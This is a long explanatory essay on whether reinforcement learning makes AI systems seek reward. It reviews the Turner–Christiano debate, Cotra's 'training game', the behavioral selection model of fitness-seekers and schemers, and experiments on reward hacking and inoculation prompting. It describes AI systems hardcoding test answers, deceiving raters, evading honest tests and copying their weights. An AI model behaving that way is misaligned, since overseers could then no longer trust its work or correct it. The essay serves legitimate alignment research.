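Richard Ngo, who had written about the same distinction in *AGI safety from first principles*, thought that Turner had stated it "far too strongly". Turner had said that any reasoning that starts from the premise of reward optimization is suspect until it has other support. Ngo replied that fewer people had used the premise mistakenly than Turner assumed. Turner partly conceded the point. He had cited *Reward is Enough*, a paper by well-known reinforcement learning researchers, as proof that the field was confused, but when he rechecked it he found that he had misread part of it.

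Turner and Ngo also disagreed about what developers should do. Turner had advised researchers to stop looking for reward functions that would be safe to maximize and to think instead about what kinds of cognition a reward schedule builds. Ngo pointed out that researchers can expect a grader that rewards lying to produce less honest agents, even without a full theory of how reward shapes cognition. Turner agreed, but doubted that anyone could tell whether more elaborate improvements to a reward signal produce better motives.

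Ngo's third objection is to the conclusion itself. If an agent will probably come to value reward strongly as a means to other things, that is some reason to think it could come to value reward for its own sake, unless very different processes produce the two kinds of value. In humans the line between them isn't sharp. People who start out wanting money for what it buys sometimes end up wanting money for its own sake. Turner's steps explain why reward would not be the first thing an agent wants, but they do less to explain why an agent that values reward as a means couldn't later come to value it for its own sake.

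Byrnes proposed the weaker claim that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. I think the argument supports that claim, which is roughly the same as the 2019 one. Turner's stronger claim, that the agent will not try to maximize reward, also depends on the steps about what early networks represent, and he later changed his mind about one of those steps.

### What Turner withdrew in 2025

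By 2025, language models were well known for cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay. In a follow-up on his website, TurnTrout, he argued that it did not, because a model that hardcodes the answers to unit tests is gaming a specification, whereas the essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal itself. He admitted that he had almost conceded the point before remembering the difference.

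Turner has since withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning to become a system's main goal, and that early on a system wouldn't know about reward. Humans do start out this way, since they value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models have read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present in the first episode and training can strengthen them. Turner had noted in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analyzed what pretraining would change. In a note now under the blue-wall reply in the TurnTrout copy, he concedes that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts".

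This concession is bigger than it may look. In the three-feature policy, it amounts to having the "this will be rewarded" feature on from the start, so that feature's weight rises exactly as fast as the trash weight. Gradient starvation no longer protects the trash goal either, because if a model first learns to do well by working out what the grader wants, that computation could leave later ones little to gain. And a model that understands its training before the training has given it any goals has no trash-related goals to protect, only whatever preferences it picked up from text. The reply about selection still holds, and evolution is still a counterexample, but neither favors trash over reward.

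Turner now divides the 2022 essay into three claims:

- Reward is not the optimization target by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals.
- Systems trained with reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal.

He stands by the first two, and would even if someone trained a reward optimizer. He thinks the evidence so far supports the third, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never tampered with its reward function. But he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of the point about pretraining. He also worries that models learn the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, come to see themselves as smart AIs, and act accordingly. And he thinks giving a language model the priorities one wants has proved easier than he expected, so a developer could simply tell a model to prioritize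 reward.

### What would prove the prediction wrong

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer. According to the follow-up, a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major lab or a credible replication would refute this if it demonstrated a system meeting three conditions.

1. Given a clear choice between more reward without the task done and the task done without more reward, the system chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
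2. The behavior emerged from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told the system to maximize reward or fine-tuned it on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

A second, stricter prediction is meant to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of stories about AI. To refute it, a result would have to meet all three conditions and pass at least one more test. Researchers could replicate the result in a model that had never read about AI, or show that the behavior persists after they reliably remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AIs. Without either of those, a credible analysis could show that the behavior arose from reinforcement learning alone.

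Having these written down is useful because few people on either side have committed to a number. But the third condition makes the prediction harder to disprove than one based on Turner's definition alone. A model could reliably choose reward over the task in every test and never try to tamper with the reward signal, perhaps because it sees no way to. That model would be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, but it wouldn't disprove his prediction. Turner acknowledges that there was no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering, and that researchers had no reliable way to test why a model chose an action. Later findings of reward-seeking won't automatically settle the matter either, because OpenAI's broad definition also counts models that seek reward as a means to some other goal.

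## The case that circuits pursuing reward are strengthened most reliably

Turner's argument is weakest where doing the task doesn't earn all the available reward, and Paul Christiano's reply focuses on those cases. Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, wrote in the comments under Turner's essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world could "select actions that I expect would lead to reward". He argued that this rule will tend to outperform "try to complete the task", so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps toward a better score, should favor it over time. He added that the same reasoning applies to small fragments of a policy, so it does not require the whole network to have a single aim.

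The argument needs three things:

- Reward and the task come apart somewhere in training.
- The model can predict what the grader will accept in those cases.
- The policy sometimes produces the behavior that the grader wrongly rewards, since an update can only reinforce what the policy did.

Christiano regarded the first as close to guaranteed, because reward and task completion match perfectly only if developers take extraordinary pains over the grader.

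### A coding agent with faulty tests

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on thousands of programming problems, each with one test. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its code passes and 0 if it fails. On 10% of the problems, the test is wrong. For example, a problem says to sort a list from smallest to largest, but the test checks for the opposite order. The agent is skilled enough to write whatever code it chooses.

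An agent that always writes what the problem asks for earns 0.9 on average. An agent that works out what the test will accept and writes that earns 1.0. So does an agent that writes what the problem asks for but has memorized the faulty tests as exceptions.

A policy with two weights shows how training would treat the first two agents. Let t be the weight on "the problem asks for this" and g the weight on "the test will accept this". On an ordinary problem both considerations favor the same answer, and the agent gives it with probability σ(g + t), where σ is the sigmoid function from the gripper example. On a faulty problem they favor different answers, and the agent gives the one that passes with probability σ(g − t). Expected reward is then

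J = 0.9 · σ(g + t) + 0.1 · σ(g − t)

and its slopes with respect to the two weights are

for g: 0.9 · σ′(g + t) + 0.1 · σ′(g − t)

for t: 0.9 · σ′(g + t) − 0.1 · σ′(g − t)

The two slopes differ only in the sign of the last term. Since σ′ is always positive, the average update always raises the grader weight by more than the task weight. When both weights are zero, the slopes are 0.25 for the grader weight and 0.20 for the task weight, so early training strengthens the two almost equally. As the agent masters the ordinary problems, the first term shrinks and the faulty problems matter more. If the weights follow the average update from zero, the task weight keeps growing until the agent gets about 98% of ordinary problems right. By then, on about 82% of the faulty problems, it also writes the wrong answer that passes. After that, the task weight falls while the grader weight continues to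 rise.

This is a small example of what Christiano claims, and a 10% error rate is enough to produce it. But the example depends on the thought "the test will accept this" already being active in the network and affecting what the agent writes. In 2022 Turner argued that this isn't the case early in training, though he has since conceded that a language model may have such thoughts from the start.

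The third agent is a problem for Christiano's side. Once an agent has memorized every faulty test, it earns 1.0 and the gradient of J is zero, so nothing in this training run would turn it into one that tracks the grader. The two agents differ only on faulty tests that the memorizing agent hasn't seen, where it fails, so training favors the more general rule only if it keeps introducing new problems.

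### Predicting the grader

Tracking the grader is easy for an agent that can open the test file. Suppose instead that it has to guess from the wording of a problem whether the test is faulty. It catches a fraction a of the faulty tests. It also mistakes a fraction b of the good tests for faulty ones, and each mistake loses a point that it would otherwise have earned. Its average reward is

0.9 · (1 − b) + 0.1 · a

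which is above 0.9 only if a is more than nine times b. An agent that catches half the faulty tests and misjudges 3% of the good ones earns 0.923. If it misjudges 6% of them it earns 0.896, and it would do better to ignore the grader and write what the problem asks for.

With faults in only 1% of the tests, a would have to be more than 99 times b. A better grader thus leaves fewer points to gain from modeling its errors and requires more accuracy from an agent that tries. Christiano's condition that the system must understand its situation matters here because a weak model that tries to predict its grader's errors may earn less than one that just does the task.

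### Behavior that never occurs

One objection from Turner's side of the debate is that trained agents often fail to maximize reward even in situations they trained on. For example, game-playing agents die in games they have played many times. A hypothetical example is a StarCraft glitch that would give DeepMind's AlphaStar an enormous reward after a sequence of exactly 300 precise actions. If AlphaStar took each correct action 90% of the time, it would complete the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts, so in practice no update would include that reward.

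Christiano didn't think this would keep the agent focused on the task. The task and the reward already differ in some ordinary work, so the agent doesn't need to find an unusual glitch. In the coding example, they differ on one problem in ten. But the agent still has to write the answer that passes. If it starts with a task weight of 4.6 and a grader weight of zero, it does so on only 1% of the faulty problems, and those problems change the weights about 25 times less than when both weights start at zero. The time the better-scoring rule takes to become dominant therefore depends heavily on the model's starting weights.

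Christiano also questioned why Turner expected gradient descent to miss a computation just because the network doesn't already perform it. He asked why Turner wasn't surprised that GPT-3, an early large language model, ever considers the meaning of words and not just the statistical associations between them. He also asked how gradient descent found that computation if the network wasn't already considering meaning.

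Turner answered that predicting text provides an exact gradient toward the right output, while reinforcement learning does not. He also argued that updates should most naturally build computations about what the agent was observing when it acted. An agent in a maze has to tell exits from walls to move correctly, so training should produce features about exits and walls. It doesn't need a feature for the computer register that triggers the updates. This reply works well for mazes but less well for the coding agent, which can't get full marks without some information about the tests, whether it models the grader or memorizes particular problems.

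They also disagreed about what counts as an explanation. Christiano said that model A getting a lower loss (a better training score) than model B is a strong mechanistic reason to expect gradient descent to learn A. Turner replied that this explains why A should appear but not the causal chain that would produce it. Christiano granted that his argument isn't a theorem. In the two-weight policy, the chain is short enough to write down because every step that raises J favors the grader weight. Nobody can do this for a network with billions of weights, where the reward-tracking computation might need many parts before any of them raises J.

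### Whether humans are a counterexample

Turner pointed out that people learn partly from rewards in the brain but don't seem to make those rewards their goal. Christiano thought this was weak evidence about a system trained to get reward, because he doubted that human motives come only from reward learning. People's fear of death and their wish for their children to succeed, for example, didn't look to him like products of reinforcement learning on some internal signal.

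Christiano also had a doubt about evolution, which he saw as a case of unfinished selection. Humans don't maximize genetic fitness, but they do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and he expected further selection to strengthen that desire.

Steven Byrnes replied that any reinforcement learning agent has "a lot else" in it. The code for a model-based agent includes a part that learns to predict the world, parts that learn from reward, a reward function and various other components. People still call the whole system a reinforcement learning agent, and Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly the same way. He called this a conjecture and agreed that the genome specifies some circuits directly, such as the one that regulates heart rate. He claimed only that the brain's reward function has an outsized effect on what people end up wanting.

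After this exchange, the human example still counts as evidence, but only weakly. Christiano is right that humans have too many other influences for us to isolate the effect of reward learning. But language models also have a large influence besides reward, which is pretraining. If the other influences on humans explain why humans don't pursue reward, pretraining might keep a language model from pursuing it too.

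Byrnes also defended Turner's point about exploration. He argued that designers will build agents that can foresee the result of dropping an anvil on their own heads and choose not to try it. The same foresight would let an agent avoid situations where reward doesn't match the task, and keep caring about the task despite the imperfect match.

Another commenter replied that this works if the dangerous situations are rare and dramatic, such as a chance to seize control of the reward. It is much less plausible if small mismatches are everywhere, as when a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by considering what the rater will like. The coding agent is in the second situation. The company chooses the problems, so the agent can't avoid the faulty tests and could only refuse, each time, to write the code that passes them.

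Byrnes granted that small mismatches favor the reward-tracking policy if other things are equal. But they might not be equal, because regularization (any feature of training that penalizes some kinds of network regardless of their score) could favor a different policy even if the reward-tracking one systematically earns slightly more.

### Cotra's version

Ajeya Cotra published a longer version of the argument the same month as Turner's essay, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, partly with ratings from people. By the time Alex can do scientific research, it also knows that it is a machine learning model, how its training works and what its raters tend to get wrong. Cotra calls this situational awareness and thinks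 these facts would be as obvious to Alex as that objects fall when dropped.

Alex can then either be straightforwardly honest or do what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means making its behavior look as good as possible to its raters. When raters are mistaken, playing the training game earns more reward. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding or softening this than by reporting it. Cotra expects modern raters to have blind spots too.

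She concludes that honesty can at best match the score of a strategy that looks for chances to deceive, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realize that deception would score higher. More thoughtful raters would change which deceptions work, but the deceptive strategy would still score at least as well as honesty. In the coding example, the company would have to fix every faulty test that the agent could recognize just for honesty to tie.

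Cotra considered whether training might settle on honesty, despite its lower score, because it is an especially simple or natural strategy. She found the arguments for this unconvincing. It seemed dangerous to her to bet that deep learning will be strong enough to produce a model like Alex but too weak to arrive at a better-scoring strategy.

A model could have various reasons to play the training game, though. Cotra's story doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward for its own sake, and she argues that most other motives would lead it to the same behavior. Her argument therefore supports Christiano's prediction about what a capable model will do in training, but it gives much less support to the claim that reward becomes the goal.

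### A model of what gets reinforced

AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris focus on this gap between behavior and motive in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They accept Turner's view that reward strengthens and weakens computations, then ask which computations gain influence through the behavior they produce.

Mallen and Shlegeris's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that affects its actions. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would act without it. One rough way to measure this is to disable the pattern, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and calculate how much the AI's action probabilities change. A pattern is selected when its influence grows. A motivation is a pattern that favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome X. They use "motivation" only to describe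 behavior and don't claim that the network contains anything resembling a desire or a belief.

The core of the model is a causal graph for one training episode of a coding agent. The reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the main path runs like this:

code the agent writes → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run power → whatever the power is for

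A pattern has "influence in deployment" if it still affects the AI's behavior once people are using the AI for real work. The arrow from reward to influence represents the policy-gradient update, which strengthens the patterns that favored the rewarded actions.

How strongly training selects for a pattern depends on what the pattern makes the agent do and how much that behavior raises the pattern's influence, which we can trace by following the arrows in the causal graph. For a motivation, we can often take a shortcut by placing its goal X directly on the graph. If a competent agent pursues X, and X rises and falls with the motivation's influence, then pursuing X will usually raise that influence too.

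Training may not strengthen a motive if the agent can satisfy it without increasing its real reward. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an agent that wants a high reward number in the log files, which only record the reward. If its best option is to pass the tests, the real reward rises too, and training strengthens the motive. But if it can edit the log directly, it can raise the number without raising the real reward, so training doesn't strengthen the motive.

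### Three kinds of motive with top scores

On this graph, an agent that cares only about passing correct tests could earn more reward by also passing incorrect ones and pleasing the reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive without this shortfall.

Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment, or something just before it on the graph. A reward-seeker is one example. Reward is the only cause of influence on this graph, so an agent that maximizes reward also maximizes its own selection. But similar agents do equally well. One might want each action to have a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. Redwood Research points out that the return on every action is then just that final reward, so this agent and an ordinary reward-seeker behave identically.

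An influence-seeker can be reinforced more reliably than a reward-seeker, because under PPO a higher return adds no reinforcement once an update reaches its limit. Suppose a safe action and a risky one both reach the limit when they succeed, but the risky one succeeds a fifth as often and earns ten times the reward. The risky action has the higher expected return, but the safe one is reinforced more reliably, so an agent that wants its own patterns to persist would choose the safe one.

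Schemers pursue something further along the graph, which they can reach only by first gaining influence. An agent that wants a world full of paperclips in fifty years has a reason to get deployed, and so a reason to earn reward now. The robot that sought points to protect its concern for clean floors reasoned the same way. Schemers may score slightly below the top because they will sometimes have reasons to risk their deployment, for example by copying their own weights to another computer. They might also mistake a staged opportunity for a real one and get caught.

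Commenters on Turner's essay discussed a puzzle about agents like this. Turner's raspberry-seeking agent avoids the valuable blueberry to protect its love of raspberries. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) seems to predict that such an agent would protect that love by taking the blueberry, since a high score would keep training from changing it. Byrnes suggested that the paper was about updates at the end of each episode, while he was imagining an agent that learns as it goes. The answer also depends on whether the update would strengthen just a desire for blueberries or the whole plan of eating blueberries for the sake of raspberries.

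The last kind is what Mallen and Shlegeris call an optimal kludge, a mixture of narrow motives that together produce top-scoring behavior. The coding agent that memorized the faulty tests is a simple kludge. The parts can be goals, habits or rules, and each may operate only in some contexts. For example, Anthropic researchers produced a model that had a motive to cheat its grader on programming tasks but behaved well in ordinary chat. If developers use only a handful of different graders, a kludge could have one motive for each and still get top scores. It is weak on new kinds of tasks that none of its motives cover, even though the model can predict what would score well there.

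Mallen and Shlegeris mention two more ways to reach a top score, which the coding example can illustrate. The company could instruct the agent to pass the tests even where they are wrong, which developers call inoculation prompting. An agent that simply follows instructions would then earn 1.0. Alternatively, the faulty tests might change the agent's beliefs but not its aims, so that it still wants to do what the developers want but now thinks they want it to satisfy wrong tests.

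The table compares these agents in the coding example. The last column gives each agent's likely response if the developers later convince it that they don't want code that satisfies wrong tests.

| What drives the agent | Average reward | Would it stop satisfying wrong tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the intended task | 0.9 | It never started |
| The intended task, plus memorized exceptions | 1.0 | Probably not on the memorized problems |
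| Reward | 1.0 | Only if it expects the grading to change |
| Paperclips, by way of deployment | 1.0 | Only if stopping helps it get deployed |
| A mistaken idea of what the developers want | 1.0 | Yes |
| Following instructions, after the company rewrites them | 1.0 | Yes |

### From "most reliably" to "at least as reliably"

Christiano compared pursuing reward with pursuing the intended task and found that training favors pursuing reward. In the behavioral selection model, too, training selects against an agent that cares only about the intended task wherever the grader makes mistakes that an AI can predict. But this doesn't establish which other motive training favors. Reward-seeking is strengthened at least as reliably as several other motives, but the scores give no reason to expect it over them.

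Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which one starts with prior probabilities and adjusts them in light of evidence. In that spirit, the odds between two motives A and B after training are roughly

odds after training = prior odds × (how well A scores ÷ how well B scores)

If A and B earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. The formula is only an analogy, since training doesn't literally multiply probabilities. But it shows that when motives tie for the highest reward, something other than reward has to determine which one the AI ends up with.

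The tie also limits what we can learn from watching models cheat. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) observes that current AIs routinely hardcode test answers, train on test data and play down problems in their own work. It concludes that their misbehavior, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. But a kludge would do all these things too. Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader can separate some of these motives. Apollo Research used this method and found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training, although the paperclip agent would also count as a reward-seeker in such experiments.

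### What breaks the tie

Mallen and Shlegeris call everything apart from selection on behavior an "implicit prior". The term covers a mix of considerations, several of which point in opposite directions.

A network might need fewer weights to represent the single goal of a fitness-seeker or schemer, which works in every context, than to represent a kludge's long list of narrow motives. This counts against kludges but doesn't separate fitness-seekers from schemers. Some people think schemers are more likely because almost any long-term goal would give a model reason to scheme, while only a few goals amount to fitness-seeking. A commenter on the post objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. That objection seems right, because there are also far more ways to fill a network with useless weights than with useful ones, and training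 still produces useful ones.

A preference for speed favors motivations that require less reasoning. A schemer that wants paperclips has to work out that it needs to be deployed to make them, and that it needs reward to be deployed, before it starts on the task. A reward-seeker can skip most of that reasoning, and a kludge can be faster still because it may respond directly to the situation. Another commenter asked whether speed is a prior at all, since slow reasoning should matter only if it lowers reward. Mallen agreed that speed matters through its effect on reward when developers penalize long answers. But a language model also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do when computing a single token, whatever the reward. Speed may matter less than it seems, because a schemer or reward-seeker could rely on quick habits for routine work and consult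 its goal only when something unusual came up.

Reward-seekers may also have an advantage over schemers because schemers depend on circuitry that training might not use. A schemer needs some circuitry for deciding to stop seeking reward when a better route to its goal appears. If no such route appears in training, nothing maintains that circuitry, and Redwood Research suggests that it could atrophy, leaving an agent that just seeks reward. This would roughly match Ngo's comparison with money, because the agent would come to value as an end what it had valued as a means. The same argument counts against influence-seekers, whose willingness to give up reward to persist would also go unused during training.

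Pretraining is another factor, and probably the most important one for current models. Many of them finish reinforcement learning without trying exploits that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to the pretrained model. Developers can also make the intended motives prominent from the start, for instance by training the model on a description of the character they want it to have. Pretraining may even influence the kind of reward a model seeks. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a March 2026 post by Anders and Alex, notes that text about AI tends to refer to a model by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. A model that absorbed this might care about reward for every copy of itself, not just in its current episode. Such a motive could survive training that does little to select against it.

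None of this has been quantified. Someone who thinks simplicity matters most will expect fitness-seekers or schemers, and someone who thinks current models stay close to pretraining will expect intended motives with kludges. Mallen and Shlegeris don't think a model must end up with a top-scoring motive, because real training doesn't optimize behavior arbitrarily hard.

### Developers, history and reflection

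The simple graph leaves out the tests that developers run before releasing a model. With testing included, reward is no longer the only cause of influence, and a pure reward-seeker no longer ties for the top score. Developers can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A strict reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency before deployment. An influence-seeker or a schemer would refuse in order to avoid notice.

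Honest tests work only if the model believes the offer. If developers keep retraining a model until it passes, they may instill a motive that is harder to detect. So testing could produce the intended motive or one of the most dangerous ones, depending on how well the developers can tell them apart.

The graph also describes a single episode with no history. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that tries a certain cheat early in training, gets caught a few times and stops. It never discovers that a subtler version would have worked, so it ends up with a lower-scoring motive than the graph predicts. They concede that their model won't be much help if most of training is like this, with each update depending on what earlier updates happened to build. That is close to Turner's picture of training. His disagreement with Christiano is therefore partly about how much the order of events matters,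 which the behavioral selection model doesn't settle.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, praised the post but objected that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen agreed in a May 2026 clarification, writing that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Mallen compared this with human culture, noting that selection in the ancestral environment explains some of what people want, but much comes from ideas people developed and passed on. AIs that can remember, communicate and influence their own learning might similarly change their motives after training ends.

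Reward-seeking may not survive that process well. Redwood Research argues that an AI whose goal is confined to the current episode has little reason to pass that goal on, so even a weak long-term goal alongside it could prevail over time. The concept of reward also stops making sense in many situations outside training. For example, an AI with complete control over its own reward process would have to decide what scoring well still meant, if anything.

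## Whether reward strengthens the reasoning behind an action as well as the action

Turner and Christiano disagree about which computations training favors, but both assume that rewarding an action also strengthens the thinking that led to it. Researchers can test this assumption fairly directly in language models, because the models write down much of their thinking before they answer.

The assumption that reward strengthens the reasoning behind an action is partly true for written reasoning, because REINFORCE and GRPO apply an answer's score to all of its tokens, including the reasoning. Suppose a coding agent writes "I could hardcode this, but I'll solve it properly", and its solution earns a reward. The update makes the thought about hardcoding more likely too. We can't tell from the formula whether an agent that keeps earning rewards after such thoughts will eventually start to hardcode.

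Some experiments on this question used reinforcement learning, and others used supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers collect example answers and train a model to make them more likely. If the examples are the model's own answers and researchers keep only the good ones, the first update has the same direction as a REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for each answer they kept and 0 for the rest. After that the methods differ, because supervised fine-tuning keeps using the same examples while reinforcement learning collects new ones from the updated model.

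### Two models under the same reward

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train two small language models on Countdown, a game about combining numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, are about the same size, and both started with low scores. After 250 steps of PPO with four attempts per problem, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

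The researchers suspected that the models' habits explained the difference. They used another language model to count how often each checked a result, abandoned a failing approach, set a subgoal or worked backward from the target. Qwen did all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its scores rose as checking and backtracking became more common. Llama did little of either throughout training.

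To test whether the habits were the cause, they first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them, then ran the same reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or beat Qwen. Two control versions removed the reasoning or replaced it with placeholder text of the same length. Llama stayed at 30–35% with these, so longer answers alone didn't help. Solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers helped Llama just as much as correct ones.

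The habits could also come from pretraining. The researchers trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, chosen and rewritten to contain frequent checking and backtracking. After reinforcement learning, it matched Qwen. Training on the same amount of mathematical text with few of these habits made little difference.

This is good evidence that what reinforcement learning builds depends on what the model already does, but weaker evidence that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it. Checking and backtracking help a player win, so Christiano would also expect training to strengthen them.

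When Llama started with all four reasoning habits, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backward faded. Each of the latter two survived when researchers had taught Llama only that habit and backtracking. PPO's baseline may explain the fading, because a habit that is equally common in successful and failed attempts isn't reinforced on average, even if it appears in many successful ones.

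The reward may not account for all of the change, either. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained language models with random rewards, which carry no information about the answers. Performance stayed flat under methods that follow the true policy gradient, but PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a simple choice problem, GRPO also shifted the model toward options that were already likely. Gandhi and colleagues' controls varied the model but not the reward, so PPO may have amplified some of Llama's new habits regardless of the reward. But a shift toward likely behavior would not explain why two of the four habits faded.

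### Cheating learned from honest answers

A better test would reinforce thinking that doesn't contribute to the result. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, came close to this with supervised fine-tuning. (This is the same Turner, who suggested the idea and mentored the project.)

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each came with several test cases, one of them wrong. They also instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for the wrong ones, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. Under this instruction, the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and used a second model to screen out remaining cheats. Azarbal then checked the data by hand and removed two or three cheats that the second model had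 missed, leaving 146 honest examples.

They then trained the model on these examples in two ways. One kept the instruction that invited cheating, and the other deleted it, so the model learned to give the same answers to the plain problem. On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the instruction cheated less than before training, while the model trained without it cheated more, even though every training example ended in an honest solution.

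The reasoning in the examples suggests why. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a test incorrectly listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model identified the error and noted that it could add a workaround, then wrote correct code. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. Because the instruction had been deleted, the model was learning to reason this way about ordinary problems.

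Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even when the text has no visible connection to the trait. Subliminal learning should not carry over to a different model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less. But for every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

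Turner said the result supports the view that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. It shows that what a model learns from an answer can depend on the reasoning as well as the outcome. But the effect appeared only when the researchers changed the prompt between collecting the answers and training on them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model on the prompt it was responding to. Cheating fell in the version that kept the instruction, which is closer to reinforcement learning with a perfect grader. The researchers say their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

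They also didn't train a model on the code alone, with the reasoning removed. Several commenters asked for this test, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. Without it, something about the code could still have caused part of the effect. One commenter proposed that the model's final answers were more fixed than its reasoning, so training changed the reasoning more, and the changed reasoning then changed the answers. That would explain why honest examples made GPT-4o-mini worse but improved models that already often reasoned about cheating.

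Azarbal and a larger group later reversed the same technique and applied it to reinforcement learning. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, and is then trained as if it had answered a more permissive prompt. The aim is for the model to behave well by habit, even when its instructions would allow worse behavior.

### Giving permission to cheat

Another way to test the assumption is to keep the rewarded behavior the same and change the apparent reason for it. Inoculation prompting does this by requesting the undesirable behavior during training. Two groups published papers on it in October 2025, and both used supervised fine-tuning.

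Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both traits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

The same method works on a more worrying problem, emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the model still wrote insecure code but showed far less of the wider misbehavior. A more specific prompt about subtle errors in code also worked, but a control prompt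 with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on solutions that passed one visible test by hardcoding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test, the model later hardcoded less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without the request. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the prompt isn't enough by itself. The exact wording also mattered in an experiment on flattery, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

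Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the behavior less surprising, so training has less to change. A policy with two weights shows how this could work. Suppose the weight on "this is a coding task" is −3, so the model cheats on about 5% of tasks. If training rewards cheating until the model does it 95% of the time, that weight has to rise to 3, and the model will cheat just as often after release. If the prompt also includes an instruction to cheat, with a weight of 6, the model cheats 95% of the time before any training. Training then changes almost nothing, and the rate without the instruction is still 5%. If training continues until the model cheats 99% of the time, the two weights share the increase, and the rate without the instruction rises to about 10%.

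This also explains why Wichers and colleagues found that the inoculation prompts that produced the most bad behavior before training generally worked best. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model had not learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts made it cheat.

### The same method in reinforcement learning

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic extended inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models that learned to cheat in a realistic training setup also became misaligned more broadly. Inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%. The researchers used the same prompt when the model acted and when the algorithm updated it, but left it out when they tested the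 model afterwards. Anthropic has since begun to use inoculation prompting in training Claude.

MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other kinds of misalignment, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. On this account, rewarding a model for cheating without permission strengthens both the cheating and a general picture of the kind of AI that would cheat.

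*Shallow Beliefs* independently replicated the main result in September 2026. Its open-source experiments used reinforcement learning, with four or five runs per setting. Reward hacking increased misalignment, and inoculation prompting reduced that misalignment. The researchers also tried to inoculate a model by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents instead of adding a prompt. Tests suggested that the model had absorbed the intended belief, but it still became more misaligned when it learned to cheat. An inoculation prompt still helped models fine-tuned this way. Perhaps a belief offers little protection unless it is active when the model cheats, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

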